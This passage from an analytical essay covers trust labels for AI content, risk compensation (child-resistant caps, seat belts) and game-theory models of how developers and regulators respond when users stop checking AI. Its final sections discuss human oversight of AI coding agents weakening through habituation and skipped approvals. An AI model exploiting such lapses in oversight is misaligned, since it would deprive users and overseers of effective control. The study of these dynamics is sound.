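The experiment shows that stated trust can fall without a matching change in what people intend to do. It does not show how much people overtrusted the chatbot, because it had no comparison group with an honest chatbot and nobody knew who was in the right in each conflict.

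Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, similarly found that people can know a message comes from AI without resisting it. In 2024, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some nothing about the author. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. It rose as much in the AI-label group as among people told nothing, even though nearly 95% of the AI-label group believed the label. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most about 1.7 points, less than a fifth.

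The researchers had corrected the factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is as good from a machine as from a person, so this isn't overtrust either. Calling the model an "expert" may also have cancelled out some distrust. The result should disappoint people who want labels to protect voters from AI propaganda, but not those who only want voters to know who wrote a message.

The lack of any change in policy support in the British survey is harder to interpret. The article may not have persuaded anyone, which would have left the label no influence to weaken. The survey couldn't test this because everyone in it read the article.

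### The case for labels

People want to know when they are looking at AI-generated content. Of the CISPA participants who had seen labels, 76% wanted them on real social media platforms and 14% did not. In the focus groups that preceded the survey, people also wanted labels to help them tell artists' own work from AI images. These are reasons to label content whether or not labels make people's beliefs more accurate. But a government would be wrong to treat this popularity as proof that labels protect people, because the same survey found that labels slightly worsened people's judgement overall.

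All the labels that Wittenberg and colleagues tested reduced belief in misleading images. One that combined "AI-generated" with a warning that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. However, someone has to check the image's claim before adding such a warning, whereas software can often detect an AI image from marks in the file.

Labelling true content may remedy the effect on unlabelled content too. When Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on false headlines and a "Verified" label on some true ones, the implied truth effect disappeared. Readers could then see that nobody had checked the headlines with neither label. Höltervennhoff and colleagues similarly propose certifying authentic content, and point out that YouTube has begun to state in video descriptions when a file's records confirm that a camera captured the footage.

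Labels and the marks behind them can be useful even if they change no viewer's mind. A platform can use them to show people fewer AI-generated videos. YouTube's labels sometimes name the company whose tool made a video, which gives an investigator somewhere to start. A regulator can count labelled posts to see whether platforms are doing what they say.

These uses depend on the marks surviving. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them wherever the format allowed. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs of AI, yet the platforms labelled only 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. When the researchers downloaded their posts, most of the original marks had gone, although OpenAI's and Google's detection tools could still recognise some files. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the files it had labelled. If someone saves a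 fake from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the file may therefore lack the information the next platform needs to label it.

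## When protection makes people less careful

People who trust a safety measure may stop taking their own precautions. There is still little evidence on this from AI, but researchers have debated it for fifty years through studies of medicine bottles and cars, where they can count deaths.

### Two reasons to take less care

Better protection can be a sensible reason to take less care. A driver with better brakes can stop in a shorter distance, so driving slightly faster may be no more dangerous than before. James Hedlund, in a lecture on injury prevention, says that people may "use up" the extra safety.

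*User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (Evans, 1991) describes an experiment that measured how much of an added safety margin drivers give up. Drivers in a stationary car chose the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming car, and the researchers switched the stationary car between strong and weak acceleration. Strong acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin. They gave up 0.37 seconds of it, or 74%, by accepting shorter gaps, so they were still a little safer than with weak acceleration.

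The *lulling effect* occurs when people take less care because they believe a measure protects them more than it does. Suppose a guard on a machine removes 20% of the danger. A worker who knows this may relax slightly, while one who thinks it removes 80% will behave as if the machine were almost harmless. An observer would see both workers taking less care, and would need evidence about their beliefs to tell which one the guard has lulled.

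Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, looked for evidence that protection makes people less careful in a field test of child-resistant cigarette lighters with 200 people. Participants thought the new lighters were safer but showed no clear sign of overestimating their safety. Viscusi and Cavallo estimated that the design would prevent far more fire injuries than any loss of caution would cause.

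### The aspirin cap

In 1972, the US government began to require caps on aspirin bottles that young children would struggle to open. The law behind the rule asked for packaging that was "significantly difficult" for children under five to open. Many people called the caps "childproof", although, as *Chasing red herrings* points out, the law did not require packaging that no child could open.

In the mid-1980s, the economist Kip Viscusi studied the effects of the safety caps. Aspirin poisonings had been falling since before 1972, and he found no further drop that he could attribute to the caps. Poisonings from other painkillers, which were not yet required to have safety caps, rose above their earlier trend. He estimated the increase at about 3,500 young children a year.

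Viscusi (1985), in *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, blames this partly on parents. Some left the safety caps off. Others overestimated how much the caps could do, and some of their carelessness spread to medicines without safety caps. Only the last two explanations count as lulling in the strict sense. A grandparent with arthritis who leaves a stiff cap off may know the danger, and needs an easier cap more than a warning.

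Viscusi concedes that he could not separate the effect of the rule from other changes in behaviour during the 1970s. Sales of aspirin's competitors were growing, for example, which would have led to more poisonings even among the children of careful parents.

The argument still had political influence. Paul Rubin, a former economist at the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the rule, used the argument in 1991 to call for informing consumers instead of regulating products. In *Why Regulate Consumer Product Safety?*, he wrote that people who knew the government did not regulate a product would not be lulled into neglecting their own safety. He also wrote that no reliable public evidence showed the CPSC's policies had saved a single life.

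### Counting deaths instead of poisonings

Deaths had fallen a great deal by then. The US public health agency CDC reported that 58 children under five died from swallowing aspirin or its substitutes in 1970 and 18 in 1978. But how much of the fall the caps caused depends on how fast deaths would have fallen without them. If deaths would have fallen by 5% a year anyway, there would have been about 38 in 1978, so the caps would have prevented about 20 that year. With a fall of 10% a year, the caps would have prevented about 7, and with 14%, none.

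The underlying fall was probably substantial. Glied (1999), in *The Value of Reductions in Child Injury Mortality in the U.S.*, reports that the accidental death rate among American children under five fell by 58% between 1960 and 1990. Pedestrian deaths, which bottle caps could not have prevented, fell about as steeply as poisoning deaths.

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, therefore compared deaths from medicines with the general trend in children's accidental deaths and allowed for changes in how much medicine people used. He published one study of prescription drugs in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1996 and one of aspirin in 2002. The agency had already issued its own estimate for both kinds of medicine.

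| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscusi, mid-1980s | Poisonings from aspirin and other painkillers | No drop for aspirin due to caps; about 3,500 more a year from other painkillers |
| CPSC, by 1993 | Deaths from aspirin and prescription drugs | About 700 fewer since the early 1970s |
| Rodgers, 1996 | Deaths from prescription drugs, 1974–1992 | Up to 45% lower; about 460 fewer |
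| Rodgers, 2002 | Deaths from aspirin, 1973–1990 | About 34% lower; about 90 fewer |

CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* gives the figure of 700 as a staff estimate, and the press release *National Poison Prevention Week Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* (1993) says only that caps "may have saved" that many. Rodgers's two studies together imply about 550. All these estimates come from the agency that enforces the rule, but they rely on death records, which leave less room for judgement than poisoning reports do.

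### Why the studies disagree

A cap can prevent deaths without preventing many poisonings. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*, a recent medical review, describes caps mainly as a way to delay a child until an adult arrives. A child who has swallowed two tablets by then counts as one poisoning, the same as a child who has swallowed thirty. If caps led many children to swallow two tablets instead of thirty, the number of poisonings would hardly change.

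Viscusi's test was also less likely than Rodgers's to detect a benefit. The law lets manufacturers sell one package size without a safety cap, for households without young children, so some of the aspirin poisonings Viscusi counted came from bottles without safety caps. His data ended around 1980, while Rodgers had at least another decade of deaths to study.

The two researchers also chose different baselines. Viscusi compared poisonings with their own earlier trend, while Rodgers compared them with the trend in other fatal accidents. If parents in the 1970s became more careful with medicines than with traffic or swimming pools, Rodgers's method counts the effect of that extra care as an effect of the caps.

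The review adds that more than half of child poisonings still involve substances in child-resistant packaging. This could happen even if the packaging worked well. If 90% of containers had such packaging and it halved the risk, 82% of poisonings would come from those containers (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10)).

Rodgers's studies do not test Viscusi's most alarming claim, because they count only deaths from medicines that had to have caps. A full count of the lives saved would subtract any extra deaths from medicines without caps. That number is probably small. In 1989, according to the CPSC's press release, 55 young children died from swallowing medicines or household chemicals, while poison control centres received nearly a million calls about actual or near-miss poisonings. At that rate of about one death per 18,000 calls, an extra 3,500 poisonings would cause about one death every five years. Even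 if those poisonings were 100 times as deadly, they would cause about 19 deaths a year, fewer than the 29 a year that caps prevented on Rodgers's figures.

The caps therefore probably saved lives on balance. Some adults clearly undermine them, though. *Comparing closure compliance and ease of use for consumer product packs* cites research in which people left such packages open or stored them within children's reach. Viscusi's claim that the caps caused thousands of poisonings from other medicines is much less certain, though nobody has disproved it.

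Not everyone overrates the caps, either. *Caregivers' knowledge, attitudes, and practices regarding household product safety and poisoning prevention* reports a Saudi survey of 1,917 people in which 39% agreed that children find medicine packaging hard to open and 35% disagreed.

### Drivers in safer cars

In the 1960s, the US government required new cars to have seat belts, padded instrument panels, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety features (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) estimated how many people would have died without these rules and concluded that drivers had responded by taking more risks. He found that fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died, and total road deaths did not fall (summarised in Chicago Booth Review, *Why Trump Is Deregulating in the Wrong Way*, 2025).

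In Peltzman's account, drivers can know exactly how much a seat belt helps and, without any false sense of security, still choose to give up some of the added safety for a faster journey. But the seat belt doesn't protect pedestrians, who are exposed to the faster car.

Peltzman has since called the study "a primitive piece of work" and tells people to wear their seat belts. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says his critics accept that people respond to protection but disagree with him about how much they respond.

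Most later estimates of offsetting behaviour are smaller than Peltzman's. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some extra risk-taking, but the direct benefits of the safety devices seemed to "swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with better data and found little or none. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) was more pessimistic. It predicted that American highway policy would reduce deaths only modestly, partly because of drivers' reactions to compulsory restraints and partly because the policy also raised speed limits.

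Seat belt laws provide the best test because American states adopted them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that belts saved lives, though fewer than the government estimated. It found no significant sign that drivers took more risks. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) extended the data to 2019 and found that deaths among people in vehicles fell by 5% to 9% where police could stop a driver simply for not wearing a belt.

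If wearing seat belts had made drivers more reckless, more pedestrians and cyclists should have died. Most of Anderson and colleagues' estimates show no such increase. But when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed a rise in these deaths after states strengthened an existing belt law, so some drivers may have taken more risks.

The study most favourable to Peltzman is Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. It followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes significantly reduced collisions or injuries. The researchers suggest that drivers used the added safety to travel faster, but they had no data on speed. Only 16 of the 646 accidents in their sample caused an evident injury or worse.

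The estimate is very imprecise because there were so few injuries. Airbags appeared to reduce the chance of such an injury by about 20%, but the margin of error runs from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase. The government's engineers had predicted a reduction of 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. The result is therefore consistent both with drivers not changing their behaviour and with drivers becoming careless enough to cancel the entire benefit.

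A complete offset is more plausible when drivers have more to gain from speed. Going faster can win a race, but it saves a commuter only a few minutes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* concludes that safety improvements in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

### How far care can fall

Whether a protective measure does net harm depends on how well it works and how much care people took before. In a hypothetical town, young children try to get at a bottle of medicine 100 times a year. Parents stop 90 of these attempts by keeping the bottle out of reach, and the other 10 end in a poisoning. A new cap stops half of the children who reach the bottle, which cuts poisonings to 5. If parents then relax and stop only 80 attempts, 20 children reach the bottle and 10 get it open, as many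 as before the cap. If parents stop fewer than 80, there are more poisonings than there were without the cap.

If parents originally miss a share *m* of attempts and the cap defeats a share *r* of the children who reach the bottle, the cap does net harm once parents miss more than:

*m* / (1 − *r*)

This is the same arithmetic as for growth in a product's use. For parents who start by stopping 90% of attempts, it gives these limits:

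| Share of children the cap defeats | Share of attempts parents must still stop |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 10% | 89% |
| 25% | 87% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 0% |

A cap that stops nine children in ten can't do net harm in this town, even if parents stop taking care altogether, but a cap that stops one in ten does net harm if parents' care falls by slightly more than one percentage point. The top row describes a measure that only reassures, such as a sticker that says "child-safe" on an ordinary bottle. With such a measure, any drop in parents' care leads to more poisonings.

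Careful people have the most to lose from relaxing. If parents go from stopping 90% of attempts to stopping 80%, twice as many children reach the bottle. If parents had stopped only half the attempts to begin with, they could stop none at all, and a cap that defeats half the children would still leave the town no worse off.

The margin also shrinks if parents become less careful with other medicines. Suppose children make another 100 attempts on a second medicine that has no safety cap, so that the town starts with 20 poisonings. If parents relax equally about both bottles, the cap that defeats half the children does net harm once parents stop fewer than about 87% of attempts, compared with 80% when only the first medicine is counted.

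### Conspicuous, weak and misunderstood

A rule meant to raise trust is most likely to make people less safe when the safety measure it requires is easy to notice, weak, and believed to cover more than it does. The danger of a weak measure follows from the arithmetic, but there is less evidence for the other two conditions.

A safety measure can't make people less careful if they don't know about it. Evans argues that hidden steel beams in car doors leave drivers' behaviour almost unchanged because most drivers don't know the beams are there. Even a conspicuous measure doesn't necessarily make people less careful. Drivers can hardly overlook a seat belt, yet Evans thinks belt laws changed behaviour very little, and may even have made some drivers more careful by reminding them that they could crash.

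Paint makes a pedestrian crossing conspicuous but can't stop a car. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted crossings and 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the others. More people used the painted crossings, but after allowing for that, the risk was still about twice as high. Evans thinks the paint gave pedestrians a sense of security that drivers' behaviour did not justify. But the study did not measure what pedestrians believed, and people who chose the painted crossings may have differed from those who did not. A larger study for the US Federal Highway Administration, by Charles Zegeer and colleagues, later found no difference in risk on two-lane roads and a higher risk at painted crossings on busy roads with several lanes.

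Viscusi's finding about uncapped painkillers is the main evidence that people extend their trust beyond what a safety measure covers, but it is also the most doubtful part of his case. An AI seal could have a similar effect, though this is an inference from medicine bottles. A user who sees the Swiss Digital Trust Label on a chatbot might check its answers less often, even though the label may not require them to be accurate. The closest evidence from AI is the bacteria experiment, in which people who saw a certificate were slightly less vigilant, but vigilance is not a measure of harm.

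No study described here varied all three conditions together, so the claim that they are worst in combination is also an inference. A regulator could test this claim on a particular seal or notice by recording people's precautions, as well as their opinions, before and after the seal or notice is introduced. This would mean counting the medicine bottles that adults leave open or within children's reach, or the planted errors that users of an AI system fail to catch.

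## How developers respond when users stop checking

If customers stop checking a chatbot's answers, the company that makes it can spend less on accuracy without losing them. Users' loss of caution could then do more damage than it does with child-resistant medicine bottles, because the chatbot would get worse as people grew less careful, while a bottle cap works just as well after parents relax.

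*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this possibility with game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the model, trusting a developer means checking its product less often. This definition comes from work such as *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025), which treats trust as a shortcut that saves people the effort of constant checking. Strictly speaking, checking less is a form of reliance rather than trust, but researchers can observe it directly.

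### Ten rounds with a developer

In the game, a user and a developer interact for ten rounds, which could be ten weeks of using a chatbot. The developer chooses at the start whether its AI will be safe or unsafe and can't change this later. The user gains 4 from each round of safe use and loses 0.8 from each round of unsafe use. The developer gains 4 whenever the user uses its AI. Safety reduces the developer's payoff by *c* = 0.5 a round, and unsafe AI brings a penalty of *v* for each round of use. These values are illustrative, not estimates for a real product.

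A check costs the user *k* and always reveals whether the AI was safe. Users can follow five strategies:

| What the user does | Average per round with a safe developer | Average per round with an unsafe developer |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the AI and never checks | 4 | −0.8 |
| Never uses the AI | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every round and stops using the AI if it is unsafe | 4 − *k* | −0.08 − *k* |
| Checks every round, but only a quarter of the time after three safe rounds in a row | 4 − 0.475*k* | −0.08 − *k* |
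| Checks every round, but only a quarter of the time after three unsafe rounds in a row | 4 − *k* | −0.08 − 0.475*k* |

Users who check lose 0.8 once and then stay away, so their average loss over ten rounds is 0.08 per round. They keep checking after they leave, in case the developer improves. The figure of 0.475 is the average number of checks per round when three checks are certain and each of the other seven rounds has a one-in-four chance of a check, which gives 4.75 checks in ten rounds.

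Against users who never check, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round (4 − 0.5) and an unsafe one earns 4 − *v*, where *v* is the penalty. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the unsafe developer earns more than the safe one (3.9), but with a penalty of 1 it earns less (3.0). Against users who check and leave, the unsafe developer gets paid in one round out of ten, so it averages 0.39 a round under the weak penalty.

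Most markets would contain both kinds of user. If a share *x* of users never check and the rest do, an unsafe developer's average earnings per round are:

(4 − *v*) × (0.1 + 0.9*x*)

| Share of users who never check | Unsafe developer, penalty of 0.1 | Unsafe developer, penalty of 1 | Safe developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | 3.50 |
| 50% | 2.15 | 1.65 | 3.50 |
| 80% | 3.20 | 2.46 | 3.50 |
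| 95% | 3.72 | 2.87 | 3.50 |
| 100% | 3.90 | 3.00 | 3.50 |

At the weak penalty, unsafe AI becomes more profitable than safe AI once about 89% of users never check. Below that level, the developer earns more from safe AI, so roughly one user in nine checking is enough to protect the other eight. This protection depends on the developer selling everyone the same product. A developer that could tell who checks would give careful users the safe version and everyone else the unsafe one.

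### Why careful users give up

Bashir and colleagues assume that users and developers copy whoever is doing better. Suppose every developer is safe and each check lowers a user's payoff by 0.5. Users who never check get 4 a round, those who check less after three safe rounds get 3.76, and those who always check get 3.5. Users therefore drift towards not checking. Each user is right to stop, because one user's checks hardly affect what a developer does, but if enough users stop, developers start to do better by making unsafe AI.

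Checking becomes worthwhile again only after some developers have turned unsafe. The payoffs imply that if a check costs 0.1, a user does better by checking than by using the AI blindly once about 7% of developers are unsafe. That threshold rises to 51% at a cost of 0.5 and 80% at a cost of 1. Once 83% of developers are unsafe, even a user who never checks would do better to give up AI, so when the cost is high, users start checking again only when the market is close to collapse.

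When checking takes little effort, there can be an equilibrium in which 89% of users never check, 11% check less after three safe rounds, and 7% of developers are unsafe. Neither side gains by changing its behavior. A few developers must remain unsafe, because otherwise users would have no reason to check. Bashir and colleagues rule out equilibria of this kind, but the payoffs in their model allow them when unsafe AI does users net harm.

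### Three long-run outcomes

Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes in which a market can settle for good:

| Outcome | When it can last |
|---|---|
| Developers are unsafe and nobody uses their AI | Unsafe AI does users net harm |
| Developers are unsafe and everyone uses their AI | Unsafe AI is still worth using, and the penalty is lower than the cost of safety |
| Developers are safe and everyone uses their AI without checking | The penalty is higher than the cost of safety |

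Simulations of a market with the weak penalty of 0.1 started with equal numbers of every kind of user and developer. When checks cost little, developers quickly became safe. When a check cost 0.5, the market went through cycles in which users checked less, developers became less safe, and careful users became common again. When a check cost 1, users who never checked dominated at first, developers exploited them, and most people then stopped using AI.

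The safety achieved with cheap checks is less secure than it looks. According to the paper's stability conditions, a market in which every developer is safe cannot last if the penalty is lower than the cost of safety and checks cost anything. When checks are very cheap, the market drifts away from safety only slowly, so safety may survive for a long time.

A strong penalty removes this problem. In simulated markets of 100 users and 100 developers, a penalty of 1 led most users to adopt AI without checking it. This was safe because developers no longer gained by cutting corners. But a strong penalty gives developers no reason to be safe when nobody uses AI, because an unsafe developer without users incurs no penalty, while safety still lowers a safe developer's payoff by 0.5 a round.

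The model's strongest support for raising trust is that, at a penalty of 1, developers gain by becoming safe once more than half of users adopt AI without checking it. About 14% is enough if the new users check the AI and leave when it is unsafe. A campaign that persuaded people to try AI could therefore help move the market from the worst outcome to the best, and it would need to persuade fewer people if it also encouraged them to check.

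Bashir and colleagues also simulated users and developers who learned from their own experience instead of copying others. At the weak penalty, developers mostly stayed safe even when checking lowered a user's payoff by 1, because some users still checked occasionally. When checking lowered it by 2, safety collapsed, but 56% of developers stayed safe if the simulated players experimented more often. A market seems to be safer when some users keep checking even though it isn't worth it to them.

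### When regulators can cut corners too

So far the penalty has been fixed, as if regulators always enforced the rules. In *Trust AI regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2026), regulators choose whether to enforce them. Regulators here include private auditors as well as public agencies. Users in this model never check the AI, and trusting it means using it.

A regulator receives 4 in funding whenever someone uses AI. Enforcement costs it 0.5, and punishing an unsafe developer costs the regulator another 0.5 and the developer 1.5. The regulator gets the funding whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always does better by not enforcing them. Developers then have no reason to pay for safety, and a larger fine doesn't change this because the regulator never imposes it.

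One remedy is to reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. Suppose everyone uses AI and the reward is 2, which leaves 1.5 after the cost of punishment. Regulators then do better by enforcing the rules if more than a third of developers are unsafe (0.5 / 1.5), and developers do better by being safe if more than a third of regulators enforce the rules (also 0.5 / 1.5). But as with public credit, a regulator that prevents every offence earns nothing. When most developers are safe, regulators have too few offenders to catch and stop enforcing, so unsafe developers return. Alalawi and colleagues find that this cycle can repeat indefinitely.

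The other remedy depends on users who adopt AI only if its regulator has a good reputation. A regulator that stops enforcing would save 0.5 but lose 4 in funding, so it keeps enforcing even when every developer is safe. It would still gain by enforcing if only some users were this discerning and the rest used AI regardless, as long as the discerning users made up more than one in eight (0.5 / 4).

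This remedy fails when enforcement is expensive. If enforcing the rules costs 5, a regulator loses money by doing so, even if all its funding depends on enforcement. Discerning users then refuse the AI, even when it would have been worth using despite its faults. In that case, they would have been better off trusting it unconditionally.

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had language models play users, developers and regulators. The language models trusted less and broke the rules more often than the players in mathematical models. Incentives for regulators worked when users trusted fully, but cooperation could get worse when users' trust was conditional. Language models are a poor substitute for real companies and customers, but the result suggests that discerning users may help less when everyone expects the worst of each other.

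Alalawi and colleagues also assume that users learn a regulator's reputation without effort. In the six-country experiment on enforcement, even a high fine barely raised trust in a regulator, so real users may react too weakly to discipline anyone. A public agency's budget also doesn't usually depend on how many people use AI. A private certifier's income may depend on its reputation, but its fees can also reward leniency, as TRUSTe's did.

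### What a reassuring rule does to developers

Neither model includes a seal, a label or a publicity campaign, so we have to infer their effect from the payoffs. If a new seal reassured users and the share who never check rose from 80% to 95%, an unsafe developer's earnings under the weak penalty would rise from 3.20 to 3.72, above the 3.50 that a safe one earns. Developers that were safe before the seal would then have a reason to become unsafe, even though the penalty and the cost of safety had not changed.

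At a penalty of 1, the same seal does no harm, because an unsafe developer still earns only 2.87. It also helps users by sparing them checks they no longer need. A measure that raises trust without strengthening penalties or making checks easier therefore weakens the discipline users impose on developers, but strong penalties can make full trust safe.

Some seals also make checking easier. If a certifier tests the product often and withdraws the seal when it fails, users can look at the seal instead of testing the product themselves. Published audits and accuracy figures can do the same. If they cut the cost of a check from 0.5 to 0.1, users have reason to become vigilant once 7% of developers are unsafe, rather than 51%.

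South Korea's AI law currently has the less promising combination. Its notices may reassure people, but while most fines are suspended, *v* is close to zero in all but the most serious cases, so users have to provide most of the discipline on developers.

### If a check can miss the danger

The argument depends heavily on checks always revealing unsafe AI. If each check finds the problem only 30% of the time, an unsafe developer keeps a careful user for an average of 3.2 rounds out of ten instead of one. Under the weak penalty, 15% of users would then have to check to deter developers from offering unsafe AI, up from 11%. With a 5% detection rate, 52% would have to check. With a 2% rate, unsafe AI would be more profitable even if everyone checked.

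Many AI failures are closer to the bottom of that range. A user can check a chatbot's answer against its source, but one rejected job applicant can't tell whether hiring software discriminates. Even the employer might need to review hundreds of decisions to see a pattern.

The employer may also have little reason to check. Both models assume that unsafe AI harms the person who decides whether to use it. With hiring software, the employer makes that decision, but applicants suffer most of the harm. If biased software is worth as much to the employer as fair software, the employer's self-interest gives the developer no reason to make it fair. Only the penalty can do that, and it has to exceed the cost of safety.

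Penalties may also deter developers less than the models predict. In Bashir and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer pays a penalty *v* in every round of use, whether or not anyone has noticed the danger. A real regulator has to discover the violation first, often through complaints. Suppose the fine is 10, and the regulator catches 2% of unsafe rounds through its own inspections and up to another 8% through users, in proportion to the share who check. If half of users check, the average penalty is 0.6, which is more than the cost of safety. If only 5% check, it falls to 0.24, and an unsafe developer earns about 3.59 a round, slightly more than a safe one. Strong penalties therefore make full trust safe only if regulators can detect violations without users' help.

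The model also excludes developers who behave well until users trust them and then cheat. Perret and colleagues include such partners in their games and find that people who check less after a good start can still do well. The same seems true in Bashir and colleagues' market under the weak penalty. If users check a quarter of the time after three safe rounds, a developer that turned unsafe in the fourth round would earn about 24 over the ten rounds, compared with 35 for staying safe. Cheating would earn more only if users checked less than about 4% of the time.

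Occasional checks can work better than constant ones. Perret and colleagues allow for partners who sometimes break the rules by accident. Someone who checks every round and retaliates at the first mistake can ruin a good relationship, while someone who checks less often misses some mistakes and continues the relationship. Similarly, a user who abandoned a good AI product after one error would lose its benefits.

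### Evidence from people

Laboratory experiments support the model's assumption that people check less when checking costs money. Goeschl and Jarke had 152 people play a repeated trust game, in which one player risks money by relying on another. When players had to pay to find out how their partners had behaved, they trusted their partners as much as before but checked less, and did most of their checking in the early rounds. This resembles the strategy of checking at first and then relaxing.

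*How Monitoring Influences Trust*, a study of similar games, reports that players behaved well when they knew in advance that their partners would monitor them, and exploited their partners when they knew they would not be monitored. The partners did not expect this. They took good behaviour under observation as a sign of good character, and then trusted too much when they couldn't monitor. If users or regulators make the same mistake with AI companies, a good result in an announced audit could win a company more trust than it deserves.

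A field experiment found something similar among computer repair shops, where repairs cost 80% more when the shop knew that an insurer would pay, according to the University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers*. *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers* (Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter, 2016) attributes most of the difference to unnecessary parts and overcharged working time. In a survey, repair shops said bills were higher mainly because insured customers were less likely to worry about the cost. The shops could tell which customers were insured, so the presence of careful customers did not protect the insured ones. However, some shops may have found it easier to overcharge an insurance company than a person, so the effect may be smaller for customers who simply trust the shop.

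The best evidence that AI users become less careful comes from programmers who use AI agents, which write code and carry out tasks such as running commands. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of AI-written code. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between each reviewer's earlier and later reviews, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between reviewers' first and latest reviews. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues suspect habit, but they did not measure the code's quality, and better code could also explain the changes.

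Programmers may also be careful about one risk but relaxed about another. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 programmers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command, without looking closely. Even careful code review would miss a command that deleted files or exposed a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

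Users who stop approving each action don't always stop supervising. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes records from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. New users let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of steps, compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped routinely approving actions and instead intervened when something looked wrong, which could be just as effective if they notice the right problems.

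None of these studies shows an AI company making its product less safe because users had stopped checking. The closest evidence about companies comes from Gujarat, where factories polluted less after their auditors became more honest, but those auditors reported to a regulator, not to customers. AI companies do have the information needed to respond as the model predicts. Anthropic already has records of how often its customers approve an agent's work without looking, whereas a repair shop has to ask whether a customer is insured.
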